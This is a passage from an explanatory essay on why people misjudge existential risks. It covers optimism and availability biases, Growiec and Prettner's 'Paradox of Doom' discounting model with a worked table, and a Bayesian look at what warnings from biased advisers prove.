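People also tend to underestimate danger. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked more than 250 students to compare their own chances of 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them and bad ones less likely, though they could not all be right. An inventor with the same optimism may accept that projects like theirs are dangerous but expect their own to be an exception.

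People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall examples. Nobody can recall humanity going extinct, so this habit makes extinction seem unlikely however high the risk is. Schubert and colleagues note that the same habit leads people to neglect new kinds of risk and very large disasters.

Profit and prestige can be just as powerful, as in the races to clone the insulin gene and to develop AI. They can lead people to take a risk even when they judge it correctly. Restraint can be profitable too, as Anthropic's critics allege.

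### "The Paradox of Doom"

Believing in an existential risk might not make people more careful. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that people who expect extinction become less patient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it.

Their model has two yearly risks, a person's own death (m) and the extinction of humanity (M). Someone who cares only about themselves multiplies the value of a benefit t years away by

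(1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t,

because they must escape both to enjoy it. Someone who cares equally about their descendants can ignore m if births replace deaths, since a child will enjoy the benefit instead. But no child survives extinction, so (1 − M)^t remains. If such a person comes to believe that M is 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the weight they give to a benefit 50 years away falls from 95% to 61%.

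Growiec and Prettner think this helps explain why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes. The one exception they allow is that people may pay for a measure if they believe it would lower the risk. That exception includes many of the important cases, because hardly anyone would pay for a measure they expected to fail.

Suppose a measure would end extinction risk for good, and people also discount the future by 1% a year for other reasons. The table gives the measure's present value in years of life.

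| Extinction risk | Measure works at once | Measure takes 50 years to work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 9 | 5 |
| 1% a year | 50 | 18 |
| 5% a year | 83 | 4 |

As the danger grows, a measure with immediate effect becomes more valuable. The paradox appears only in the second column and only at high risk, when people doubt that they will live to see the result. It therefore explains weak support for slow projects, such as basic safety research, better than it explains opposition to a pause. It is also a theory about how people would reason, and Growiec and Prettner did not test whether frightened people actually save or plan less.

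### What a bias can prove

A belief that comes from bias is poor evidence, but it can still be true, since a person who fears every new machine will sometimes be right.

Suppose one technology in ten is dangerous, and a cautious adviser objects to 95% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the harmless ones. Her objection raises the chance that a technology is dangerous from 10% to about 15%. If she objected to everything, her objection would leave the chance at 10%, but in neither case would it be a reason to think the technology is safe.

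If a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous, approval from an enthusiast who approves 90% of dangerous technologies and 99% of harmless ones lowers that chance only to about 9%. His objection raises it to 53%, because he so rarely objects. This is a reason to take the warning about mirror bacteria seriously, since some of the scientists who issued it had spent years working towards the technology.
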